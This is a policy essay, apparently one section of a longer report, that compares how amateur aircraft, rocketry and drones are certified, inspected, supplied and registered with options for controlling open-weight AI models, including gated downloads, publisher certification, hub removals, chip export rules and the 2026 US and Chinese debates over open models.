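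The Tripoli Rocketry Association (2024) wrote its own safety code to meet or exceed the fire codes, so that members don't each need a copy of those codes. At a Tripoli launch, the safety officer can refuse any flight, and nobody else on the range, including the person running the launch, can overrule a safety decision. Members may fly only motors within their own certification level, except on a certification flight.

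Certification also allows members to do riskier things. Tripoli lets members at Level 2 or above fly motors that are not commercially certified, including home-made ones, though the code restricts the propellants and bans casings that could burst into sharp pieces. The hobby began as a way to stop teenagers from making their own motors, but it now lets some adults make them after they have shown competence with bought ones.

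### Inspection during construction abroad

British and Canadian builders have to show their work to somebody else before they close it up, which the FAA only recommends.

In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) can investigate an amateur-built aircraft itself. For simpler types, according to the CAA's *Amateur Built Aircraft* (2005), either of two associations may investigate on its behalf. One covers microlights, and the other, now called the Light Aircraft Association, covers light aircraft more generally. The CAA then issues its approval on the association's recommendation. The process includes approval of the design and inspections at suitable stages of the build and at the end.

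Canadian regulations require amateur aircraft builders to inform the transport minister before they start, and to make the aircraft available for inspection during construction and again before the first flight. The inspection during construction covers areas that nobody can reach after final assembly, though inspectors need not open parts that the kit maker delivered closed. The builder remains responsible for the design, and Transport Canada, the federal transport department, says that passing the inspections doesn't mean anyone has approved the design.

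Private inspectors do this work for the department. They can also issue an aircraft's first certificate, according to *MD-RA Inspection Authorities (Canada)*. Transport Canada's *Minister's Delegate* (2002) required candidates to complete three sample inspections under supervision and have no aviation convictions. An appointment lasted 24 months. An inspector who had not completed a final inspection in that time had to do one under supervision before reappointment.

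An Alberta builder described a final inspection in a blog post, *Final Inspection of Aircraft by MDRA rep* (2022). The inspector flew in on his own amateur-built aircraft and spent just under two hours inspecting the builder's. He asked the builder to change two bolts, secure two cotter pins better and add two placards. The builder finished the corrections the next morning. One satisfied builder's account can't show how well the system works, but it shows that the burden can be small.

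### What independent inspection could have caught

A fatal crash in Australia shows why inspections matter and how easily a club's system can miss them. On 17 May 2020, an Osprey 2, a wooden amphibious aircraft built from plans, was climbing on a test flight near Maitland, New South Wales, when a witness saw white smoke. A hose had come off the oil cooler, and the engine lost its oil and failed. The pilot, who was alone, lost control while trying to glide to a runway and died.

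Investigators traced the leak to a damaged fitting, which did not match the old hose attached to it. According to ATSB's *Collision with terrain involving amateur-built Osprey 2 amphibian aircraft, registered VH-WID* (2022), an independent inspection would probably have missed the damage to the fitting, because the builder would already have pushed the hose over it. But an inspector might well have noticed the hose's poor condition.

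Nobody independent had inspected the aircraft at any stage of this builder's work. The Sport Aircraft Association of Australia (SAAA), the club that supports amateur builders, recommended at least three visits from a technical counsellor, a volunteer adviser. It also intended an independent counsellor to do a final "nuts and bolts" inspection, but its instructions did not say so clearly. The builder was a counsellor himself and believed he didn't need another.

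The next safeguard was the authorised person, an SAAA member whom the regulator had appointed to issue certificates. The club's procedures required this inspector to receive a risk assessment completed by the builder and a counsellor, but he accepted one that no counsellor had signed. On his first visit in March 2018, he found loose wing bolts, twisted control cables, a loose engine mount and wing skins that had come unstuck from the ribs. He stopped the inspection and returned after the builder had fixed the faults. He then issued the certificate, noting that the quality of the build was "fair".

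The risk assessment could also have raised doubts about the pilot. The builder had filled in the form with an experienced test pilot in mind, but that person became too busy. The replacement had worked as a flight test engineer, which is a different job, and had only about 100 hours in command of an aircraft. Nobody repeated the assessment. The certificate didn't name the test pilot, so the builder didn't have to report the change.

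Only one of the authorised persons the ATSB interviewed had been checking that a counsellor had signed the form. The regulator audited their paperwork but didn't check the signatures, because it treated the form as the club's own requirement.

After the crash, the SAAA made three inspections compulsory and barred counsellors and authorised persons from inspecting their own aircraft. It also revised its manual so that certificates name the test pilot. Most of these changes replaced optional advice with steps that someone has to verify.

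### Does closer oversight prevent accidents?

There is no good comparison of accident rates between countries that inspect during construction and those that don't. In Kitplanes, Wanttaja points out that the NTSB praised British rules on flight-test plans and Canadian rules on fuel tests but did not compare accident rates. A contributor to the forum thread *NTSB report into home builds* claims that British amateur-built aeroplanes are now about as safe as certified ones. The post gives no figures, so it doesn't show that inspections work, but it is a reason to look for data. Even with good figures, differences in weather, aircraft and pilot training would make it hard to isolate the effect of inspections.

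Australia might have provided a better test, because it kept its older building rules when it introduced American-style ones in 1998. The older rules required approved designs and official inspections during construction. From 1999 to 2010, aircraft built under the older rules accounted for 34 percent of amateur-built aircraft accidents, and those built under the newer rules accounted for 38 percent. In the rest, the aircraft had switched from one set of rules to the other or investigators couldn't tell which applied. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau could not say which rules were safer because it did not know how many hours each group had flown.

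The causes of American accidents give a rough idea of how much inspections could achieve. Structural failures are already rare, which may be partly due to voluntary checks, so inspecting the insides of wings would prevent few further accidents. Wanttaja found 94 accidents involving fuel systems from 2001 to 2010. Eleven happened on a first flight, and one of those was fatal. A compulsory fuel test that prevented all eleven would have avoided about one accident a year. Far more of the deaths occur when pilots lose control, which inspections can do little to prevent.

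Checking workmanship also misses design problems. In the early 1990s, the Australian regulator's test pilots flew the Lancair 320, a fast kit aircraft, and found it poorly stable in pitch, so it didn't reliably return to its original speed after a disturbance. The regulator refused permits for 49 unflown aircraft until their builders fitted a modification costing about $2,000. The manufacturer's supporters objected that more than 300 Lancairs had already flown 40,000 hours in 11 countries.

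The ATSB considered this one of the most important safety events in Australian amateur aviation. Yet its later accident study counted 11 accidents in Lancair 320s between 1988 and 2010, the second-highest total for any amateur-built model. The modification may have prevented other accidents, but the accident record can't show whether it did.

### Why fliers accept a club's authority

Rocketry clubs can enforce their rules because they control things that fliers need. Online communities of people who modify AI models control much less.

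High-power rocket fliers need open land, launching equipment and permission to use the airspace. A club supplies all three in one place, so a safety officer sees each rocket before it flies. Someone modifying a small AI model needs only a computer at home. A model hub resembles a launch site in that many people gather there, but they come after they have modified the model and can publish it elsewhere if the hub rejects it.

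Insurance also helps clubs enforce their rules. Landowners are more willing to lend a field if a policy covers injury and damage, and Tripoli's cover depends on following its safety code. A club that ignores the code may lose both its insurance and its field. Hobbyists can download a free model without insurance, and an insurer would struggle to set a price without knowing how often such models cause harm. Insurance is more plausible for a business that runs a modified model for paying customers. Its insurer could require safety tests and raise the premium after an incident.

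Clubs can also take privileges away. The NAR revokes the certification of anyone who falsifies an application, which ends that person's access to its high-power launches and to large motors. An online community can close an account, but the owner can often open another in minutes and keeps every model already downloaded. A ban hurts someone who has built a reputation under one name much more than someone whose models have had a few dozen downloads.

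Online communities have one advantage over a launch field, because anyone can examine a published model at any time and report what they find, while a safety officer sees each rocket briefly. But outsiders can't examine a model that somebody keeps private, and volunteers may prefer to test how well a model writes rather than whether it has lost its safeguards.

### Identity checks and gated downloads

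An AI developer that keeps the weights of a strong model can control access to it. Since 2025, OpenAI has required some business customers to verify their organisation with a government identity document before using certain advanced models. In 2026 it added a scheme that lets verified security workers use its models for more hacking-related tasks.

Unlike a pilot certificate, these checks establish a person's identity rather than their skill. Skill is the wrong thing to test for preventing deliberate misuse, because a skilled biologist or hacker could do more harm with a model than a beginner. Since the attacks of September 2001, most foreigners have had to pass a US security check, unrelated to their ability, before learning to fly. Access to models with dangerous capabilities would likewise need some evidence of a legitimate purpose, such as a job defending a company's network, though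 this evidence isn't conclusive because employees can misuse access too.

Developers of open-weight models can also check people before letting them download a model. In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied individually. About a week later, someone put the weights on a file-sharing network.

One dishonest recipient can defeat this kind of gate by leaking the weights. If a developer approves 1,000 people and each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With 10,000 people, a leak is almost certain. With hosted access, a dishonest user gets only their own use of the model, and the developer can end it. Gated downloads can't keep a popular model away from criminals for long, but they can still be useful for a few weeks of outside testing with a small group, or for contacting users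 when somebody finds a fault.

### Certifying people who publish modified models

Certification makes more sense for people who publish models than for everyone who experiments at home, because a published mistake can reach strangers. A hub could start with something like the drone test, asking people to complete a short free course before their first upload. The course would explain that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, how to check for this, and what to put on the model card. It would cost little and would probably help well-meaning beginners most.

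A stricter version could borrow from rocketry. Candidates would fine-tune a small model, test it for harmful responses before and after, repair any damage and describe the result accurately. An experienced member would question them about their choices. The hub could then give their models a visible mark or rank them higher in search results. As with rocket motors, the required level could rise with the danger of the base model, so someone adapting a small translation model would need only the free course.

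Such a certificate would go out of date faster than a pilot's. Methods of modifying models change within months, so it would make sense to retest holders regularly, much as Canadian inspectors' appointments are limited to 24 months. Passing the test would still be weak evidence about any particular model. Rocketry clubs deal with this by inspecting every rocket, but a model hub would have to automate most checks and save human reviewers for the most popular or most dangerous models.

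The larger limitation is that certification addresses only carelessness. Someone who removes safeguards on purpose may be highly skilled and could pass easily. A club can make members promise not to remove safeguards and expel those who do, but this works only on people who value membership.

### Exclusion, evasion and capture

Certification can exclude people who would do no harm. Identity checks are a particular problem for dissidents and others with good reasons to publish anonymously, and for people without an accepted document. Fees and lengthy tests would favour companies over hobbyists. Rocketry has reduced this problem by adding supervised routes. The NAR requires Level 1 applicants to be 18, but members aged 14 to 17 can fly H and I motors under a junior programme. A hub could likewise let an anonymous newcomer publish with an experienced sponsor, or exempt low-risk models altogether.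 Allowing the same anonymity for the most dangerous models would remove the main benefit of the identity check.

People can also evade certification. Someone who fails a hub's test can publish on another site or pass the files to friends. Pilots' licences are useful even though some people fly without them, but the comparison only partly carries over to AI. An uncertified modifier can work unseen and copy a model to thousands of people. An unlicensed pilot still has to keep an aircraft somewhere and take off in view of others. Certification could reduce accidental harm by people who cooperate, but a regulator should not count on it to stop deliberate misuse.

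Another danger is capture, in which insiders run the system for their own benefit. They may be too lenient with friends or too harsh on outsiders. The Osprey's builder belonged to the volunteer group that was supposed to check other people's aircraft. In Canada, a builder who posts on an aircraft owners' forum as kearney complained that delegated inspectors had misapplied the rules and been unhelpful in resolving the dispute. The builder appealed to Transport Canada, and the inspection service later published a procedure for such disputes. In AI, large developers could write a test that only their own customers find easy to pass, or use safety as an excuse to keep out competitors.

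Some safeguards are simple. The NAR bars relatives from judging a candidate, and the SAAA now stops its inspectors from approving their own work. An appeal to a public authority helps people whom a club has treated unfairly. A second club also limits the power of the first, and the NAR and Tripoli honour each other's certifications at their launches. But when there are several clubs, people can look for the most lenient judge. Australia's regulator told the ATSB that its records system had no automatic alert to warn an inspector that another had already refused a builder a certificate. Competing certifiers of AI publishers would need to share their refusals and have a reliable way to recognise the same person under a different name.

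## Controlling materials, kits and downloads

When a regulator can't monitor every builder, it can sometimes monitor the few companies that supply them. Thousands of Americans fly high-power rockets, but only a handful of companies make the motors.

Aviation authorities rely less on controlling materials. Anyone may buy a kit, plywood, aluminium or an engine. The FAA can leave those sales unrestricted because an inspector must still see the finished aircraft before it flies. No government inspector sees a rocket, so controls on motor sales matter more.

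### Buying a large rocket motor

Toy shops sell small model-rocket motors to almost anyone. The fire code for high-power rocketry lets dealers sell larger motors only to adults whom the NAR or Tripoli has certified for that size. The flier of the 400 newton-second rocket in our example would have to show the dealer proof of Level 1 certification.

The certification check works because fliers have to keep buying propellant. Many large motors have a reusable metal case, but each flight uses up the propellant, so someone who loses their certification soon runs out. Making propellant at home takes skill and equipment, and mistakes can cause serious injury. A certified flier could still pass a motor to a friend, but it would allow only one flight.

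### Is rocket propellant an explosive?

For years the US government also tried to control motors as explosives. Most high-power motors burn ammonium perchlorate composite propellant (APCP), a rubbery solid containing an oxygen-rich salt and usually powdered metal. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had long listed APCP as an explosive material. In practice the bureau exempted motors with up to 62.5 grams of propellant. At a typical 2,000 newton-seconds per kilogram, that much propellant produces about 125 newton-seconds, less than the smallest motor that requires Level 1 certification.

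The NAR and Tripoli sued in 2000. The case became more urgent in 2002, when Congress passed the Safe Explosives Act, which extended the permit requirement to people buying explosives within their own state. Hobbyists who wanted larger motors had to give fingerprints, pass a background check and arrange approved storage that the ATF could inspect.

Federal law defines an explosive as something whose primary or common purpose is "to function by explosion". The ATF argued that this covered APCP because it deflagrates, which means it burns very fast, though more slowly than a detonation. The clubs replied that it burns much too slowly to count. If the flame in the example motor passes through 15 millimetres of propellant during its two-second burn, it advances at 7.5 millimetres a second, while a detonation travels at thousands of metres a second.

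The trial court deferred to the ATF's expertise in 2004, but in February 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington reversed that part of the ruling. The judges wrote that the ATF's explanation "lacks any coherence". The ATF had not said how fast a material must burn to deflagrate, and it had given no measurements of APCP burning in normal use. The court sent the question back to the ATF and left the listing in force, without deciding whether APCP was an explosive.

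The ATF reached the same conclusion later that year with a new explanation. In March 2009 the trial court rejected that explanation too and struck down the classification. The ATF then stopped regulating APCP as an explosive, so hobbyists no longer needed a federal explosives permit or explosives storage for these motors. They still needed a club certificate, and rules on shipping hazardous goods, fire safety and airspace still applied.

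The ruling therefore removed one of two checks on the same buyers and left the one that tests whether they can fly a rocket. Nobody can say whether accidents rose as a result, because nobody counts high-power flights. The reason the ATF lost is more useful for AI, because an agency that wanted to list certain open-weight models as dangerous would need to say what makes a model dangerous and measure it. The section on thresholds showed how hard that is to measure.

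### Blueprints for printed guns

A file is much harder to control than a rocket motor, because it isn't consumed when someone uses it. The American litigation over 3D-printed guns is the closest precedent for open weights.

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, published design files for the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. Within days the State Department told the group to take the files down while it decided whether posting them was an unlicensed arms export. The group complied, but by then people had downloaded the files about 100,000 times and put copies on file-sharing sites.

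Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the order violated its right to free speech. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to let it publish while the case continued, partly because nobody could undo publication if the government later won. In 2018 the Trump administration settled, agreed to allow publication and paid almost $40,000 of the group's legal costs. Several states then persuaded a judge in Seattle to block the change. Wilson had already put files online again, and after the judge's order he began selling them to American customers by post, which the order didn't forbid.

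The government later moved control of most such files from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In 2021 another appeals court lifted an order that had kept the files under the State Department's rules. Under the Commerce rules, anyone who posts a ready-to-print file for a gun's frame or receiver on the open internet needs a licence.

These cases settled which agency was in charge and what procedures it had to follow, but not whether a gun file is protected speech. Determined people could still find the files, and designers in other countries published new ones for better guns than the Liberator.

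Governments have had more success with physical parts. In March 2025 the US Supreme Court voted seven to two to uphold a rule that treats at least some gun kits as firearms. Sellers must put serial numbers on those kits and run background checks on buyers. A printed gun also needs ammunition, which governments can regulate. Most harmful uses of a language model need only a computer, so there is usually no later purchase to control.

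### Developers and hubs

Control of an open model starts with the developer that trained it, because only the developer can keep the weights from circulating at all. Governments have mostly not restricted developers from releasing weights. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the Biden administration's January 2025 rule on AI technology restricted exports of weights above a certain training threshold but exempted open ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule (Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025)).

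A government has much more power over a closed model than over one that thousands of people have downloaded, because no order could switch off all the downloaded copies. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for customers worldwide.

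Model hubs can refuse a file, delete it or put it behind an application form. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from an abusive message board, though copies remained available elsewhere. Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code, and its rules ban sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. But it has hosted thousands of models whose names indicate that someone has removed their safeguards. A hub that objected to these models could find many of them with a simple search, at least until uploaders renamed them.

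### Payment firms and Civitai

Payment companies have changed a hub's rules faster than any regulator has. In April 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content after pressure from its payment providers. In May its card processor dropped the site anyway because it still allowed adult material. A few days later Civitai banned all models and images that depict real people, citing payment companies' requirements and new laws in the United States and Europe.

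The ban removed a large, searchable collection from the site where most people looked for such models, but copies remained elsewhere. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the number of "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai at the end of 2024. Others may have moved to private groups, where nobody can count them.

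Payment firms can act only against sites that need their services. A hobbyist who gives models away doesn't need a card processor, although the hub that stores them needs income. Civitai turned to other ways of taking money, including cryptocurrency. Card companies are also hard to hold accountable, because they can shut out lawful material without publishing their reasons or offering an appeal. Their main concern is their own reputation. In this case their pressure led to a good rule on deepfakes, but they could just as easily press a hub to drop a model they merely found embarrassing.

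### Cloud hosts and chips

Cloud companies matter most for the largest models. A model with two trillion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up a terabyte, which would fill the memory of more than thirty of the best consumer graphics cards. Most people who want such a model must rent machines or use a copy that a company hosts.

Hosts have generally helped open models spread. Microsoft and Amazon both offered DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model, within about ten days of its release in January 2025. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report those training large models that could be used for malicious hacking, but the Biden administration left office without finishing the rule. Even if hosts verified their customers, those that only rent out machines might not know which models were running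 on them.

Regulators can limit the training of new models by controlling access to chips. A Commerce Department rule restricts American AI chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they can't import. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) says the rule took effect on 19 November.

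The same report, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies, suggests the rule could slow Chinese open models considerably. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, normally leaves six months between major releases but expects to need twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion weights, in November, but the rule could delay it into 2027.

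Safeguards against distillation, or training on another model's answers, are another obstacle. One of the people said that GLM-5.5 was late partly because these safeguards had improved. Closed developers control them directly. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic limited suspicious customers' access, banned tens of thousands of accounts and made its models' reasoning harder to extract. The company says that this cut the reasoning available for copying by 90 to 99 percent.

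How much distillation matters is uncertain. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites an OpenAI strategist who doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance, and a researcher, Nathan Lambert, who thinks it is becoming less important. The delay to GLM-5.5 is some evidence that distillation still matters, but that evidence concerns one company and comes from an anonymous source.

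Chip controls and safeguards against distillation have little effect on amateurs who already have a model. Fine-tuning can take less than a day on a gaming graphics card, and no government has proposed licensing such cards.

### Washington's argument over Chinese models

In 2026 American officials came close to restricting open-weight models directly, mainly those from Chinese developers, who make most of the best ones. Officials worried about security and about Chinese companies copying American models, two problems that call for different remedies. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign groups based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale (PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026)).

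Kimi K3's announcement in July revived proposals that officials had already rejected. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that in the summer of 2025 the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that relied on its supply-chain powers to target Chinese open models. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped the draft and three other proposals, but some of them had left by July 2026. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that senior officials then spent weeks debating sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with the Chinese developers.

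| Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Supply-chain rules against Chinese open models | Officials stopped the draft in 2025 (Axios) |
| Government warning against Chinese models | Officials dropped it in 2025 (Axios) |
| Making American hosts guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches | Officials dropped it in 2025 (Axios) |
| Putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would cut off trade without a licence | Considered in 2025 and 2026, with no action by mid-October 2026 (Zhou) |
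| Stopping American cloud companies from dealing with those developers | Discussed in July 2026, then set aside (The Decoder) |
| Banning federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software built on them | In a House bill introduced on 1 October 2026 (Zhou) |
| Banning the Defense Department from using Chinese models and their derivatives | In the Senate's defence bill, not yet law in October 2026 (Zhou) |

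The defence bill comes closest to regulating amateurs' work. It counts a model as a derivative if its weights or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. The department would therefore be barred from using a hobbyist's version of Alibaba's Qwen, as it would the original. The hobbyist could still publish it, and everyone else could use it. But private companies that sell to the government might also avoid such models, because keeping two sets of software is expensive.

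### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July more than 230 companies and organisations signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published by Microsoft. The signatories argue that open weights let small organisations use advanced AI cheaply, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find faults in a model they can examine. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to use targeted legal measures against unlawful copying.

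The letter concedes that open weights, once released, are "beyond the original developer's control", which is a central point of the case against them. Its comparison with open-source software doesn't fully answer this. Volunteers who find a flaw in open-source code can publish a fix that most users want to install, but someone who has deliberately removed a model's safeguards doesn't want a fix that restores them.

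Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open weights. OpenAI still signed the letter. Anthropic declined, according to Quartz (2026), and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in a statement from Anthropic. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says the company has never sought to ban open weights as a category. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead supports keeping powerful chips out of China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

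Amodei disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. He worries that in biology an attacker might move quickly with widely available materials while a defence took years. He would settle such questions by testing models before release. Testing is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but it protects people only if developers everywhere take part, and Amodei acknowledges that the Chinese government would have to agree.

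Critics see commercial motives on both sides. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, said that the leading closed developers wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors. Chip controls and action against distillation would also slow Anthropic's rivals. On the other side, Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and cloud companies rent machines to them. These interests are a reason to check each side's evidence, but they don't show that either side is wrong about the risks.

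The letter's supporters have got what they wanted so far. In August the White House completed its voluntary arrangement for testing models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the text explicitly states that no part of it restricts open models after release. Chinese developers were never likely to take part, since they have little reason to seek the American government's goodwill.

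### Beijing considers its own limits

The Chinese government could do more than the American government to reduce the supply of strong open models. In July, Chinese officials talked with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

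Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains that the Chinese government had let the releases continue because open models win foreign users and goodwill and undercut American companies' prices. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this policy, because the government already watches the domestic internet closely. He thinks a serious increase in hacking risk to China itself is more likely to change it.

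On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Under the draft, the government could restrict exports of models that have at least two trillion weights or certain world-leading capabilities (Chan, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, 2026). Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than two trillion weights. The commerce ministry cited the danger of AI that writes and modifies malicious software (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and other hosted services.

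The draft exempts technology that developers have already released openly, so even a government with unusual control over its companies is not trying to recall published weights. The draft would also simplify licensing for open-source exports. Soon afterwards, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that two developers had registered and received permission to release models openly, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

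China has therefore created a way to restrict releases but has not stopped them. The draft's size threshold may also be easy to avoid. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on a model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. If so, regulators will have to rely mainly on the draft's separate capability test.

### Are weights speech?

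An American law requiring a licence to publish weights would face a First Amendment challenge on free-speech grounds. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech.

Earlier software cases support arguments both for and against restricting what people post online. In 2000 a federal appeals court held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption programs, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. A year later another appeals court agreed that code is speech, but reasoned that an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs was aimed at what the program did, not at what it expressed. The court upheld the order even though many copies were already online.

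Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, since nobody can read an argument in billions of numbers. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and people use models to write and to find information. A court might protect some of these uses while allowing rules about a model's dangerous abilities.

Courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before publishing. Vagle argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not the Constitution requires them. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. The Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and bear the burden of proof there. For weights, this would mean a short deadline and a published standard for refusal, which would also prevent an agency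 from repeating the ATF's mistake.

Rules that punish people for harmful uses raise fewer of these problems, and so do rules about what the government itself buys. That may be one reason Congress has started with federal purchases.

### Does copying make control useless?

Opponents of supply control argue that one surviving copy defeats it. The Liberator files, LLaMA and Civitai's celebrity models all spread after people tried to contain them. Supporters reply that most people use whatever is easy to find. Downloads from Hugging Face are concentrated in a few popular models, and not many users would know where else to look if the site removed one.

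Research on film and television piracy supports part of each argument. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh, Smith and Telang, 2020) studied court orders that made British internet providers block pirate sites. When the providers blocked one dominant site in 2012, users moved to other pirate sites. When they blocked 53 sites in 2014, piracy fell and affected users' visits to legal subscription services rose by 7 to 12 percent. The blocked films all still existed somewhere, and making them harder to find changed many people's behaviour only when the blocking covered enough sites at once.

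Removing a model from hubs is worthwhile against deepfakes and other common abuses, but it is a poor defence against rare catastrophes. Suppose 10,000 people would download a tool for making sexual deepfakes from a large hub, and 90 percent of them give up when the hub removes it. The other 1,000 can still abuse people, but there may be close to 90 percent fewer victims. Now suppose five people in the world are able and willing to use a certain model for a biological attack. They are probably its most persistent users, and all five may find a copy elsewhere.

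Controls meant to prevent catastrophes have to come before release. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, proposes two conditions for blocking a release. Clear evidence should show that the model would make mass-casualty or similar harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving access to another country. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, but he expected one to eventually.

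The second condition is hard for any one government to meet. If China stopped open releases, the best American open models would remain. By Raschka's comparison, they are about three months behind the best open model, so the immediate delay would be about that long. Defenders could use that time to repair software, but it would help little against a danger that takes years to prepare for.

Copying also matters less when a model is too big for its users to run at home. A criminal with the weights of Kimi K3 still needs to buy expensive hardware or find a company willing to rent it to them, and that company can question its customers. This protection weakens as smaller models improve.

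Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to order DNA from a company that makes it. Many of these companies compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. As with rocket motors, the check happens when the customer orders something physical, so it doesn't depend on which model gave the instructions or whether its weights are open.

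## Registration and identification

Registration links a machine to a responsible person in an official record. Marking puts a number on the machine so that people can find that record. Tracking shows where the machine is while it is in use. Most cars are registered and have a number plate but don't broadcast their position to the police. A regulator needs only the register to send owners a safety warning, but needs all three to find out who has just flown a drone past a runway.

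### How an amateur-built aircraft gets its number

The FAA often first learns of an amateur-built aircraft when the builder applies to register it, usually towards the end of construction, so the agency may never hear of a project the builder abandons halfway. To register, the builder proves ownership, for example with a bill of sale for the kit, and receives a number beginning with N. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification for Amateur-Built Aircraft*, the application for an experimental certificate must include the registration certificate, the builder's log, and photographs or drawings that identify the aircraft.

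The builder also attaches a fireproof metal plate with the builder's name, the model and a serial number, which investigators can still read after a fire. The N-number on the outside must normally be 12 inches (30 centimetres) high, but amateur-built aircraft that cruise at 180 knots or less can use 3-inch numbers, which are too small to read from the ground during flight.

Since 2020, aircraft in the busiest airspace have had to broadcast their identity and position by radio, using equipment called ADS-B Out. A homebuilt that stays around a rural grass strip does not have to, so the FAA tracks aircraft mainly where collisions are most likely.

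### What the aircraft register gets wrong

The register usually shows who owns a homebuilt but may not identify its design. In its 2012 letter to the FAA, the NTSB pointed out that builders could enter any manufacturer and model name. If one builder registers an aircraft under the kit's name and another registers the same kit as a Smith Special, an investigator counting crashes of that design could miss the second aircraft. A kit maker that found a weak part might also be unable to warn the second aircraft's owner. The NTSB asked the FAA to record the design separately from the builder. It had raised a similar concern about kit owners in 1997.

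Registers also go out of date. In 2010 the FAA estimated that about a third of its 357,000 aircraft records were inaccurate, because owners had moved, sold their aircraft or scrapped them without reporting it. The agency began requiring owners to renew their registration every three years, and has since extended the period to seven.

### Registering drones

Recreational drones resemble open-weight models more than homebuilt aircraft do, because they are cheap and numerous, and the person responsible is usually out of sight. Los Angeles International Airport documented 205 reports of nearby drones over several years starting in April 2016, but according to Defense Daily it identified and contacted the operator only once.

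In December 2015 the FAA required owners of drones weighing more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) to register. They had to give their names and addresses, pay $5, and put an identifying number on each drone. The maximum penalty for failing to register was three years in prison.

John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist, challenged the rule in court without a lawyer. In 2012 Congress had barred the FAA from issuing "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The FAA argued that the law had always required aircraft owners to register, and that it was only starting to enforce this requirement for hobbyists. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected this argument in *John A. Taylor v. Michael P. Huerta* (2017), because the rule imposed fees, duties and penalties on people who had never had to deal with the agency. The judges accepted that registration might improve safety, but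 said that only Congress could change the law.

Congress restored the registration rule within seven months through a defence act, as the D.C. Circuit's *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2018) recounts. In 2018 Congress went further and made most hobby drones subject to the same registration and identification rules as other drones.

### A number plate that broadcasts

People on the ground can't read the registration number on a flying drone, so the FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) requires drones to transmit a digital equivalent, known as Remote ID. From take-off to shutdown, the drone broadcasts its serial number, position, altitude and speed, the time, and the position of the operator's controls. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone app can receive the broadcast, but only the FAA can match the serial number to the owner's name.

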